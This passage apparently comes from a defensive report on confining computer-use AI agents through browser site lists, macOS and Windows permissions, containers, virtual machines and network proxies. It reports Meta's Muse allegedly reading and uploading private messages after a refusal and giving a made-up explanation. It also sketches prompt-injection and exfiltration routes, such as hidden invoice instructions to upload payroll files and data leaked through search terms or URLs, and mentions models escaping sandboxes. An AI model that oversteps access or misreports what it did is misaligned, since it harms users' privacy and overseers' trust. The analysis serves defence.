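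OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a middle setting, "Auto approve", which lets ChatGPT check a site's address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe. The user can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting. Permission for a site doesn't extend to consequential actions there, so ChatGPT should still ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. A website can also block an agent, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's.

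These settings are easy to lose track of. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* directs users to one settings page for Chrome and another for the built-in browser. The cloud browser has a third. An owner who wants to keep ChatGPT off their bank's website would have to check all three.

Extensions have a bigger weakness in how they enforce their limits. Chrome may ask users who install OpenAI's extension to let it "read and change all your data on all websites". Only OpenAI's own software enforces the narrower, site-by-site rule, so a bug there could expose every signed-in account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner single out Claude for Chrome as risky for a similar reason, which is that an extension can insert its own code into web pages. Google's limits for its own agent are better placed because they are part of the browser.

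### Blocked categories of site

Some sites are off limits or need extra approval, whatever the user's general setting. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known piracy sites as examples of what Claude can't open, and says Claude asks before accessing financial sites. Blocking piracy sites may keep the agent away from hostile pages, but it does little to protect the accounts the user cares most about. The rule for financial sites matters more for those accounts, though it only requires Claude to ask and doesn't block access.

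UiPath, which makes automation software, lets users of its Delegate agent block categories of websites with one click, including banking, healthcare and password managers. Choosing "Banking" added 54 sites to the blocklist. The United States alone has thousands of banks, so a small local one could easily be missing, and the agent would treat it like any other website. Anthropic acknowledges that its own categories probably have gaps.

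An incomplete allowlist is safer than an incomplete blocklist because it blocks any site that nobody thought to add. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends that employers start with a restrictive list and expand it. The list limits both where Claude can go and where it can act. If an employee types a blocked address into Cowork's built-in browser, the page still opens, but Claude's tools stop working on it.

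### Browsers without the user's accounts

An agent can't use an account that isn't signed in, and Atlas had a logged-out mode built on this idea. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode ignored existing cookies and could use the user's accounts only with specific approval. A prompt injection could still mislead the agent, but an attacker could steal much less.

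OpenAI's other equivalents are its built-in and cloud browsers. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the built-in browser doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, and recommends the extension only when a task needs existing sign-ins, tabs or Chrome extensions. The cloud browser starts with none of the user's cookies or saved passwords. When a task needs an account, ChatGPT pauses and shows a secure form, and the model never sees the password the user types into it.

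This protection weakens with use because the cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears its data. A user who signs in to the bank in March, the payroll service in April and the mail account in May may end up with a second browser signed in to almost as many accounts as the first.

For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This is a good default for research or price comparisons, and it doesn't depend on the agent recognising a dangerous site. It doesn't work for paying the invoice, which requires a profile signed in to the bank. The best the owner can do is create a profile just for that job and leave everything else signed out.

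### Opening a site without permission to use it

A site list also may not stop an agent from opening sites that aren't on it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets a computer use agent operate on any website or application by default. The person setting up the agent can turn on "access control" and enter the permitted ones. According to Microsoft's documentation for a preview version, the agent then can't act on unlisted sites but can still open them.

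In Microsoft's example, the list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser. The agent can still type into Edge's search bar and open Bing, but any attempt to click or type on Bing's page fails.

But by then the search terms have gone to Bing. If a malicious page had persuaded the agent to search for a customer's name and account number, the list would not have stopped that data from being sent. An attacker could collect the data more directly by getting the agent to open a URL that points to the attacker's server and contains the data. The agent can also take in information from the unlisted page, because its next screenshot shows the page and any instructions on it.

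Microsoft also recommends restricting the machine's web access to trusted sites, for example through Edge's policy settings. Edge then blocks the page, which closes the gap. Anthropic's employer list already covers navigation, and Chrome's check on model-written addresses targets this kind of leak. Copilot Studio can also send questions to a human reviewer. Microsoft warns that these requests don't guarantee that the agent follows a company's rules, and tells customers to also use allowlists and low-privilege accounts.

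### What the measurements cover

Published figures provide little evidence about the effect of site limits alone. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8 in its internal tests. That figure is for the whole configuration, including the model's training and the checks on its actions, so it doesn't show what the site permissions contributed. Parker writes that Google uses attack success rates to guide changes to Chrome, but gives no numbers. Microsoft reports that its tool succeeds on about 80 percent of web tasks, but doesn't compare agents with and without an allowlist.

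The closest test of an origin limit comes from Wang and colleagues, who built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and applies the same labels to anything the agent writes from it. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and prompts the user.

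The team had first tested five browsers and six models, mostly on invented pages, and found leaks both with and without an attacker. With SOPGuard, the leak rate in BrowserOS fell to zero. The agent completed tasks about as well as before but took 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer.

This is encouraging, but the zero includes only transfers made without the user's approval. Like CSAgent, SOPGuard would also interrupt the bakery's invoice to ask about the account number. An owner who sees that question every week may stop reading it, and could then approve a stolen number as easily as a real one.

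Hossen tested a stricter check. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the task authorises, such as one app's access to one account, and it rejects anything else, so the check doesn't rely on the user at the moment of action. The agent sent the attack's request in all 70 runs, and the service rejected it every time. The service also allowed all 73 legitimate requests. In another test, the user named one account and the page asked for access to another. Haiku approved the wrong account in all five runs and GPT-5.5 never did, and the service rejected all of Haiku's requests.

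A site list could have stopped some of Hossen's attacks. A user who had approved only the page to be summarised would at least have been asked before the agent opened the approval page. But in the second scenario the user had asked the agent to finish setting up the billing system, so any sensible list would have included the settings site. The attacker only had to supply the address for the agent to type there. A service can catch that only if it has access to the user's request, and Hossen had to build one that did.

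## Which applications and files an agent can reach on a desktop computer

Two sets of permissions limit what the bakery owner's agent can reach outside the browser. The operating system controls whether the agent program can see the screen, operate other applications and read stored files. The agent program then applies its own rules about which applications the model may use. Windows can run some agents in their own accounts, but a Mac agent usually runs in the owner's account, so little besides these permissions separates it from the payroll files. Apple has been rewriting the Mac's permissions since October 2026, largely because of agents.

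### Permissions made for other software

An agent on a Mac may ask for three main permissions, and Apple designed none of them for agents. OpenAI tells users of Codex, its coding agent, to grant Screen Recording so Codex can see an application, and Accessibility so it can click and type. Some agents also ask for Full Disk Access, which lets them search mail, messages and documents without opening the applications that normally display them.

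| Permission | What it lets an app do | Software that usually needs it | What the invoice requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen Recording | Capture what other apps display | Video calls, screen sharing | A view of one message and the bank's page |
| Accessibility | Read and operate other apps' controls | Screen readers, voice control | Control of the mail program and the browser |
| Full Disk Access | Read nearly all stored data | Backup and security software | Nothing |

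An agent can open a supplier's emailed invoice in the mail program without direct access to the program's files, so the owner could refuse it Full Disk Access and still have the invoice paid.

Broad access makes sense for the software in the table. A screen reader has to work in any application a blind user might open, and a backup program has to include the mail folder. These programs are predictable because a screen reader only speaks the data and a backup program only copies it to another disk. An agent gets the same access but has no fixed job, and it reads text written by strangers. Its permissions also normally last until somebody revokes them, even though a task such as paying an invoice takes a few minutes.

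These permissions also overlap. An app without Full Disk Access can't open the file in which Apple's Messages program stores conversations, but if it has Screen Recording and Accessibility, it can open Messages and scroll through the same conversations on the screen. Apple requires the user's consent for accessibility and automation (one app sending commands to another) to help stop apps from using them to get around other protections, but an app can still do so once the user consents.

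macOS 27, which came out by mid-September 2026, made the overlap more obvious. In *new popups to manage macos 27 beta 5* (2026), a discussion on the forum of Jamf, a company whose software manages fleets of Macs, an administrator noted that the old Accessibility setting had gone and that "Device Control and Data Access" seemed to have replaced it. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, relays Apple's description of what the new setting covered. An app that had it could send email, edit photos, record keystrokes and the screen, and control any other app. A small utility that arranges windows had to ask for the same power as an autonomous agent.

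### How macOS checks a request for a file

The Mac's privacy system protects certain locations even from apps that run outside Apple's sandbox, the restricted environment that many apps run in. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and removable disks among these locations.

Whether macOS runs a privacy check depends on how an app reaches a file. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains that if the user picks a folder in the usual Open window, macOS treats the choice as consent and skips the check. The same applies when the user double-clicks a file or drags it onto an app. If the app looks for files by itself, macOS intercepts the request and first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access.

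The owner can use this by saving the supplier's PDF invoice and dragging it into the agent's window. The agent then gets access to that one file but no standing permission for its folder. This is about as close to least privilege as macOS comes, and the owner doesn't have to change any settings. But the owner has to find the invoice, which was part of the job they wanted to hand over.

People tend to grant too much access because it is convenient. The Eclectic Light Company suggests Full Disk Access as the simplest first remedy when an app has trouble with a protected folder, but warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need. Ordinary file permissions still apply, so an app with Full Disk Access can't open files that those permissions deny.

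Command-line tools have no windows in which to ask for permission, so macOS traces each tool to the graphical app responsible for it. The Eclectic Light Company explains that for most tools a user runs from Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, that app is Terminal itself. Giving one of these tools Full Disk Access therefore means giving it to Terminal, and anything else the user runs there can use it too. A user who did this two years ago for a backup script may now start a command-line agent in Terminal and give it access to the whole disk without seeing a prompt.

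Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Google's Gemini CLI can all run in a terminal. Their own permission rules may stop them from using the terminal's access to files and applications, but macOS won't unless the agent program sets up a separate sandbox for its commands.

macOS 27 closed two gaps without much publicity. Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes developers who found that Apple had moved the database of privacy permissions, so an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer edit it to change the user's privacy settings. Apple had also extended protection to the support folders of some apps that run outside the sandbox. One developer noticed when Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, which is where Firefox keeps cookies and saved logins. That protects something an attacker would very much like to have, but Apple chose the apps by hand and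 so the protection doesn't extend to every browser or password manager.

### The dispute over Muse

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that can search a user's data and operate applications. Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read his private messages on his Mac and uploaded the Messages database without permission.

Meta disputed this. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse needed both Full Disk Access and a separate "Messages Connector" inside Muse, according to *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026). Aten answered that he had declined the connector and later found it switched on. His follow-up article also seemed to suggest that Muse could still read his messages after he had granted Full Disk Access and then withdrawn it. If so, macOS itself might have a security flaw, but Heer found the sequence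 of events too unclear to tell.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own app, Micro.blog, which like Muse runs outside the sandbox. macOS refused to let the app read the Messages database without Full Disk Access. When the app tried to read the database by controlling Terminal, macOS showed another prompt asking him to confirm. Jeff Johnson, also a Mac developer, tried to reproduce Aten's experience and concluded that if Muse really uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

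This makes it unlikely that Muse bypassed macOS's protection, although Reece tested only two routes and on one machine. It doesn't show whether Muse complied with Aten's refusal of the connector. The connector switch is part of Muse, so once macOS has granted access to the files, only Meta's software can enforce that refusal.

Muse initially told Aten that it had read his notifications, but Reece thinks it made up that explanation. An agent's account of how it got information is poor evidence, so a user who wants to know what happened needs a log that the model didn't write.

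The argument resumed in November, after Reuters reported that Meta employees had complained about Muse bringing up private matters unprompted. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports Meta's reply that Mac users must click to allow accessibility and screen recording, and then confirm on a settings screen. These steps guard against accidental access, but they cover different permissions from the ones in Aten's case. Accessibility and screen recording would also let an agent read Messages on the screen.

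### Apple's warning of 2 October

Two days after Reece's test, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It told developers that the permission was meant for backup apps, and that some developers were using it in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding." Apple promised additional controls and expected the risk to grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. It also pointed out that the people users communicate with lose privacy without being asked.

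Apple did not name any company in its announcement, but Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, and Heer both interpreted it as a response to Muse and similar agents.

Gruber thinks people grant so much access because they learned their habits on the iPhone. There, a user can accept every request from an app like Muse and the app still can't read their email or encrypted messages. On a Mac, accepting every request gives the app access to almost the whole startup disk. People who don't know the difference assume that Apple wouldn't offer them a truly dangerous choice. This explanation seems plausible, but Gruber had no figures, and asked Apple's shop staff to tell him whether they were seeing confused customers.

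He and Heer both worried that Apple would go too far. Heer had granted Full Disk Access to apps that aren't backup apps (Terminal, disk utilities and the design program Sketch) so that they wouldn't keep interrupting him.

### What changed in macOS 27.3 beta 2

Apple released the second beta of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. It kept Full Disk Access but made it harder to grant by accident, and it split "Device Control and Data Access" into two settings:

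- **Accessibility** is for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control. Developers need an entitlement, a special authorisation from Apple, to use it in new installations as before.
- **System & App Protection Override** is for other software that controls applications, including agents. Users can choose which applications it may control.

With the new setting, the bakery owner could let an agent operate Mail but not Messages. Hackett adds that users can also make an app ask every time it needs access. That is closer to permission for a single task. Paying one invoice can take dozens of clicks, however, so whether the requests are bearable depends on what counts as a new access.

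The user can still lift all the restrictions. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) quotes Apple's warning that an app with this level of control can reach all the user's data, see windows in the background and "capture every keystroke".

Full Disk Access has a similar choice. The dialog suggests limiting the app to selected folders and, as Bergmann (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2*, reports, warns that the Mac can't protect private information from an app with full access. The default button is "Choose Folders". According to Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, a user who wants to grant everything has to:

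1. Open the privacy settings, click the plus button and find the app on the disk.
2. Click "Bypass System Protections" instead of the default button.
3. Click a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which stays disabled until then.
5. Enter a password and click "Modify Settings".

Earlier versions usually listed the app already, so the user only had to flip a switch. The beta also removed the option of dragging an app into the list. Once an app has full access, a red stop sign stays next to it in the settings for files and folders.

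The beta adds reminders to the menu bar. One menu lists the apps that have Full Disk Access, and an indicator appears when one app controls another through System & App Protection Override. The indicator could help the owner notice an agent that is working when it shouldn't be. But it also appears for window managers, so people who use one all day may soon ignore it.

The biggest limitation of the new prompts is that they don't apply to permissions users have already granted. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that those permissions remain valid. Apple had a reason to keep them, since cancelling them would have broken backups and assistive tools overnight. But people who clicked through every Muse prompt in September, the users Apple was worried about, are just as exposed after the update. They have to remove the access themselves in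 the privacy settings, as Bergmann recommends to anyone who has tried several agents.

### Private Folders in beta 3

The third beta of macOS 27.3, out by 4 December, introduced Private Folders. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describes it as a way for an app to request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. The prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could access, according to Levytam (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) also reports that the prompt shows the number of emails.

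Including the number of items in a permission prompt helps because it describes the user's own data. "Access to mail" sounds reasonable to someone who wants an invoice paid, but a prompt that mentions 38,000 emails might make them hesitate. The number doesn't limit the agent's access, since permission for the mail folder covers every message.

macOS 27.3 was still in beta at the end of the first week of December, so Apple may change these prompts before most people see them.

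### Developers' objections

The most practical complaint about beta 2 was that an app had no way to tell macOS which folders it needed. Tsai, who develops Mac software, pointed out that an app also couldn't find out which folders the user had chosen. The developer had to explain in the app or its manual how to open the settings and what to select. Apple advised users to contact the developer if they weren't sure what to choose.

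This made users more likely to grant too much access, since someone who can't work out which folder matters may give up and allow everything. The folder requests in beta 3 resolve much of the complaint, but not the testing problem that another developer, Kevin Grant, raised. Users can allow some things and refuse others, and every combination is another case in which the app might fail. Apple told developers to make sure their apps could cope with limited access.

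Tsai also wanted a read-only option, which beta 2 didn't have. He is more comfortable sharing data with an app that can't damage it, and as a developer he would rather not ask for more access than he needs. Read-only access would prevent an agent that sorts receipts from deleting or overwriting one, but it would do less to protect privacy. Tsai worries less about apps reading his data because he blocks most of them from the internet with Little Snitch, a network filter, but an agent whose model runs on a company's servers needs an internet connection.

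Experienced users mostly objected to the nagging. Early testers on Reddit complained that they couldn't dismiss the menu bar indicator, and one called it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved. Viticci mentions that a Terminal command can apparently already turn it off. The command suits experts, but an agent with command-line access might be able to run it too.

Gruber, who had been very worried in October, decided that the changes gave users more control, and Viticci agreed. Viticci accepts that Apple benefits from discouraging outside agents while its own Siri skips the same prompts, but argues that experts can click through the warnings and everyone else gets a safer choice. He even thinks the new limits could help companies such as Meta, because people who don't trust an agent with the whole Mac might trust it with one folder. This would only help if the agent still works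 with such limited access.

The permission system doesn't always work, which is more worrying than the extra clicks. Tsai's customers keep reporting apps that ask for access but never appear in the settings, or that don't appear after the user adds them. Resetting the permissions sometimes fixes this, but in the worst cases users have had to switch off a core macOS protection or reinstall the system. If an agent had permission but didn't appear in the list, the owner would have no ordinary way to revoke that permission. When Tsai had several copies of one app on a test Mac, the list showed each copy with nothing to tell them apart, and removing one removed them all.

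### App approvals in Codex

Agent makers can add their own limits to those of macOS. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation as of May 2026, macOS permissions let Codex see and operate applications in general, and separate app approvals determine which ones it actually uses.

Codex asks for approval before it uses an application during a task. If the user chooses "Always allow", the approval also covers later tasks, until the user removes the application from a list in Codex's settings. To have Codex pay an emailed invoice, for example, the user would have to approve the mail program and the browser. If they chose "Always allow" for both, Codex would still have access to their mail when asked to tidy the desktop a week later.

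Approval for the browser is especially broad because it can include access to every account signed in there. Some actions inside an approved application may still need separate approval. Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive steps, but that is a much weaker promise than the one about applications.

Even with the user's approval, the computer use feature can't operate terminal apps or Codex itself, because either could let it bypass Codex's security policies. Nor can it authenticate as an administrator or approve the Mac's privacy prompts. If malicious instructions in an invoice led the model to seek Full Disk Access, a person would still have to grant it.

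These exclusions are sensible, and the one for terminal apps is probably the most useful, because an agent that can type into Terminal can run almost any command the user could. But many code editors also contain a terminal, and a rule about terminal apps may not cover them.

Codex can also work while the Mac is locked, if the user turns this on. It installs a component that takes part in unlocking the Mac and uses it only during an active task. While the desktop is unlocked, Codex covers every display, and it locks the Mac again if it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer. These measures guard well against a passer-by but not against a mistake in the task itself, because the owner isn't there to see it. OpenAI separately advises users to stay present for payments and account settings.

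### Whether an app approval covers the command line

An app approval in Codex covers only the applications that Codex operates through the screen. Its file access and shell commands follow the sandbox and approval settings for the conversation. Refusing the mail program therefore doesn't amount to a rule against reading mail. For the supplier's message, the limits look like this:

| Route to the message | Codex's limit | The Mac's limit |
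|---|---|---|
| Open the mail program on the screen | Approval for that program | Screen Recording and control of other apps |
| Open webmail in the browser | Approval for the browser | Screen Recording and control of other apps |
| Read the mail files with a command | The conversation's sandbox and approval settings | Access to the protected folder, or Full Disk Access |
| Type a command into Terminal's window | Blocked | Control of Terminal |

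Even if the owner denies Codex access to the mail program, a command can still read the mail if Codex has Full Disk Access and a loose sandbox. If Codex lacks Full Disk Access, macOS blocks the command even when Codex's own settings would allow it. Full Disk Access is therefore the most important of the three permissions to refuse, especially for an agent that also has a shell.

A strict sandbox might stop Codex's commands from changing files outside a project folder, but an approved desktop application can still change files elsewhere. OpenAI cautions that computer use can affect the system outside the project, and that such changes may not appear in Codex's review pane until the application saves them and the project tracks them. A user who checks only that pane could miss an edit.

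Until macOS 27.3, only OpenAI's own software enforced Codex's app approvals, a weakness they shared with the site permissions in OpenAI's Chrome extension. With System & App Protection Override, the owner can give macOS the same short list of applications, so a bug in Codex wouldn't automatically let it click in every other application. The two lists don't sync automatically, so an application that the owner approves in Codex but leaves off the Mac's list will probably not respond to the agent.

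## Separate accounts, virtual machines and remote computers

The Mac's permissions control what an agent can reach on a computer that already holds the bakery owner's payroll files and signed-in browser. The owner can instead give the agent a separate account, virtual machine or remote computer that starts without them, then add what the invoice requires rather than trying to block everything else.

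### What each arrangement shares and hides

An agent can work in a second account on the user's computer, in a container, in a virtual machine or on a computer in the cloud. Microsoft uses "container", when discussing agents, to mean a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program, such as which folders it may open. The program can still run on the user's own copy of Windows. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which software called a hypervisor keeps separate from the user's.

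| Arrangement | Shared with the owner | Hidden by default | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The operating system, programs installed for everyone, public folders | Personal folders, saved passwords, open windows | Folders the owner grants; the internet |
| Container | The operating system, and often the owner's account | Files and addresses outside its rules | Listed folders and addresses; the clipboard, if the rules allow it |
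| Virtual machine | The hardware and usually the local network | The owner's files, programs and sign-ins | Shared folders, a shared clipboard, accounts signed in inside it |
| Cloud computer | Nothing on the owner's machine | Everything on that machine | Uploaded files, accounts signed in there, company systems linked to it |

The arrangements lower in the table are generally harder to escape. A flaw in Windows might let an agent out of its account or container, whereas escaping a virtual machine requires a flaw in the hypervisor or in something the virtual machine shares with its host. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) refers to research in which language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Microsoft is therefore planning "micro-VMs", lightweight virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code.

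For an ordinary user, escape is probably the smaller worry, because a malicious invoice can do plenty of harm through a folder or bank account that the user deliberately gave the agent access to.

### Microsoft's agent workspace

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows feature that gives each agent its own account and a separate session with its own desktop. The owner can keep using the computer while the agent works. Copilot Actions, the Microsoft agent that uses this feature, began reaching volunteer testers in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

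The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses that PC.

An agent in the workspace can run any program installed for all users, although the owner can install programs for particular accounts instead. It can also open folders that every account can read, such as the public ones. For files in the owner's profile, it has to request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. According to a clarification from Microsoft, reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*, turning the feature on doesn't open these folders automatically, as some people had worried it would.

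Newer preview builds have a settings page for each agent, where the user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". Windows asks by default. Permission for one agent doesn't carry over to another.

However, the choice covers all six folders together and lets the agent write as well as read. An owner who lets the agent look for an invoice in Downloads also lets it change the payroll spreadsheet in Documents. Under Microsoft's own principles for the feature, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but "Allow Always" on six folders doesn't meet any of those criteria.

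The owner can get closer to least privilege by choosing "Never allow" and copying the invoice into a public folder, where the agent can read it without any grant. Other people with accounts on the PC could read it too. But if a bakery keeps its scanned paperwork in a public folder, the agent can open all of it without asking.

File access can also spread between the tools an agent uses. Local connectors are small programs that link an agent to apps or system functions. Windows runs many of them inside the agent's session, where they can't directly reach the user's credentials, settings or open windows. But Microsoft warns developers that a file permission belongs to the app hosting the connectors, so once the user approves access for one connector, every other connector that app uses gets it too.

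The separate account makes logging easier. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that Copilot Actions and the programs it operates run under the agent's account, which distinguishes their activity from the user's. Users can also watch the agent and take over. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes an agent ID for auditing, and Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that administrators can follow agent accounts with the usual event log tools.

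Windows can log that the agent opened a file or started a browser, but logging what a click did on the bank's page is much harder. To check the payment itself, the owner would need the bank's records.

The documentation, which Microsoft last revised in December 2025, still describes the workspace as a preview and promises more detailed controls before general release.

### Containers don't stop clicks outside them

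On 7 October 2026, Microsoft made Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) generally available. Developers or administrators list the files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC enforces the list while the program runs.

The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but not edit that configuration. Without a boundary, it might edit the server as the quickest fix and break the live site. The agent doesn't control the rules, so it can't grant itself more access.

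*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, among the agents that support MXC. Support for Claude Code is coming. An agent that supports MXC can also explain which missing permission stopped a task and ask the user or administrator to act.

How much this helps a computer use agent depends on what runs inside the container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup where the agent stays in the user's session and its tool calls and code can run in containers. A script in such a container couldn't open the payroll folder if the rules didn't allow access to it. But the agent could still open the folder by clicking on it in the owner's File Explorer, which runs outside the container with the owner's full access.

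MXC's "session isolation" avoids that problem by giving the agent its own account and separating it from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. But Microsoft planned only non-interactive sessions for the first release, and an agent that works through the screen needs a desktop.

An agent's desktop can be shared or separate within the same product. According to the coding company Cursor's *Computer use and desktop sharing*, an agent on a Mac controls the desktop session of whoever runs it. On Linux, the agent by default reuses an existing desktop if it can reach one, but it can also have its own. When authorised viewers watch or control the agent's desktop remotely, they always get an isolated one, and Cursor blocks clipboard transfer. Even with a separate desktop, an agent running under the owner's Linux account can use commands to read the owner's documents.

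Many agents have weaker separation than any of these. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four popular OpenClaw-style agents, including a security-focused one and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected runtime. It reports that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's context. They also checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the check.

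Operating systems solved that second problem long ago by having a more privileged program do the checking, and a separate account provides that protection. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques like this can fix many of the flaws, though some agent abilities remain insecure by design. They also found that running these agents safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration, which a bakery owner is unlikely to have.

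### Virtual machines and cloud PCs

A new virtual machine contains none of the owner's documents or cookies. If the agent deletes the wrong files there, the owner can discard the machine and start again. But a virtual machine has to run an entire second operating system. Microsoft says it chose a separate session for the workspace partly because a session is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

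People usually weaken this separation for convenience. A shared folder saves copying files back and forth, but an agent with write access to it can delete the originals. The risk from a shared clipboard is easier to overlook. If the owner copies a bank password on the main desktop, the agent may be able to paste it inside the virtual machine.

A cloud computer also keeps the agent off the owner's home or office network. OpenAI's cloud browser works this way for websites. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents gives companies whole remote Windows PCs for their agents to operate. These PCs normally come from a pool and return to their original state after each session, so files and sign-ins from one task shouldn't remain for the next.

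New features are already making that separation less complete. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026), published in November, announces a preview that lets agents on cloud PCs use applications that run on a company's own premises, and a private preview of persistent cloud PCs for long-running work. Companies have good reasons to want both, but an attacker who fools such an agent could reach those internal applications, and a persistent machine can accumulate files and sign-ins. However, agents connect to the internal applications under their own identities, so a company can give them narrower rights than its employees have.

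### Limiting where the machine can send data

Isolation controls what data the agent can collect, but controlling where the agent can send it requires a separate limit. Microsoft notes that software in a Windows agent session can use the internet by default. Suppose the owner has granted access to the six folders and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to upload the payroll file. The agent can read the file with its own permission and send it from its own browser without leaving its account.

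The usual remedy is an allowlist of network destinations. For the invoice, it could work like this:

1. The container or virtual machine blocks direct connections, which leaves a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, as the only way out.
2. The agent's browser asks the proxy to connect to the bank.
3. The proxy compares the address, port and protocol with its list and makes the connection.
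4. If the agent then tries to reach an attacker's server, the proxy finds no match, refuses and records the attempt.

The proxy is stricter than the site list in Copilot Studio, which let an agent open an unlisted page and only stopped it from clicking there. The proxy blocks a request to an unlisted site before it leaves, so data hidden in the web address never reaches the site.

The list is hard to get right because one web page often loads code from several other addresses. If the owner leaves one out, the bank's sign-in page may not work, but allowing too many gives the agent more ways to send data out.

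Allowing an address also doesn't restrict who receives data through it. If the list includes the owner's webmail, the agent can email the payroll file to anyone. If it includes the bakery's file storage service, the agent can upload the file to an attacker's account at the same service. Unless the proxy can inspect encrypted traffic, it can't distinguish either transfer from normal use of the service. If the model is hosted remotely, the list also has to let the agent send it screenshots.

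Early versions of MXC couldn't apply such a list by themselves on Windows. In the June 2026 preview, Microsoft's project page listed filtering by host as "not yet supported on Windows", although developers could send traffic through their own proxy. InfoQ (2026) reported that some early commentators were cautious about treating MXC as a finished security solution. The October announcement lists network destinations among the things MXC restricts.

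### Treating the agent as another user

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* turns these separate measures into a general proposal. It argues that an agent should count as another user of the computer, because it acts with a person's autonomy while holding privileges that people rarely share even with humans they trust. The article calls agents "sub-users" and would give each one:

- an account and home folder of its own, with other folders added only when a task requires them
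- a short list of commands it may run, and no administrator rights
- a network proxy that permits only listed destinations
- caps on processor time, memory, storage traffic and bandwidth.

Unix and Linux already have mechanisms for all of this, which makes the proposal easier to adopt than a new permission system such as AC4A. The proposal would also limit the damage from accidents. The article cites a Reddit report of a Google agent that wiped a user's entire disk by mistake. An agent confined to its own home folder could have wiped only that folder.

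But a user account can't allow some actions within an application and block others. If the owner wants the agent to draft emails but never send them, the article recommends withholding the sending function. It therefore proposes that applications give agents a set of commands to use instead of the screen, and that a system service check each request. Like the typed actions proposed for websites, this would help only in applications whose developers add the commands.

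### What the invoice puts back

An agent in an empty account can't pay the flour supplier. The owner has to add access, and most additions include more than the invoice requires:

| The owner adds | The agent can now | It can also |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the PDF | Read the amount and account number | Follow instructions hidden in the PDF |
| The six personal folders | Find the PDF by itself | Read, change or delete the payroll files |
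| A webmail sign-in | Find the supplier's message | Read years of mail, request password resets and send messages |
| A bank sign-in | Enter the payment | See other accounts and perhaps change transfer limits |
| Open internet access | Load any page the task needs | Send what it has read to a stranger |

With all five, the agent has its own account but can still reach almost everything that matters in the owner's. The safest way to let it pay the bill is probably to give it only a copy of the PDF, a bank sign-in and network access limited to the bank's addresses. The owner has to find the email and save the attachment, but a hijacked agent couldn't steal payroll files or search the mailbox.

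The agent could still pay the wrong person, and resetting the virtual machine wouldn't bring the money back. Some business banks let a customer add a user who can prepare payments but not release them. Setting up the agent as that user would extend the sub-user idea to the one account the agent must have.

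## Apps, sensors and personal data on phones

A phone already gives each app something like the separate account that the bakery owner would have to set up for an agent on a laptop. Android assigns each app its own Linux user ID and stops it from opening other apps' private files. iPhones also run each app in a sandbox. An agent app on the owner's phone therefore can't open the payroll app's private files, even though the same person uses both apps.

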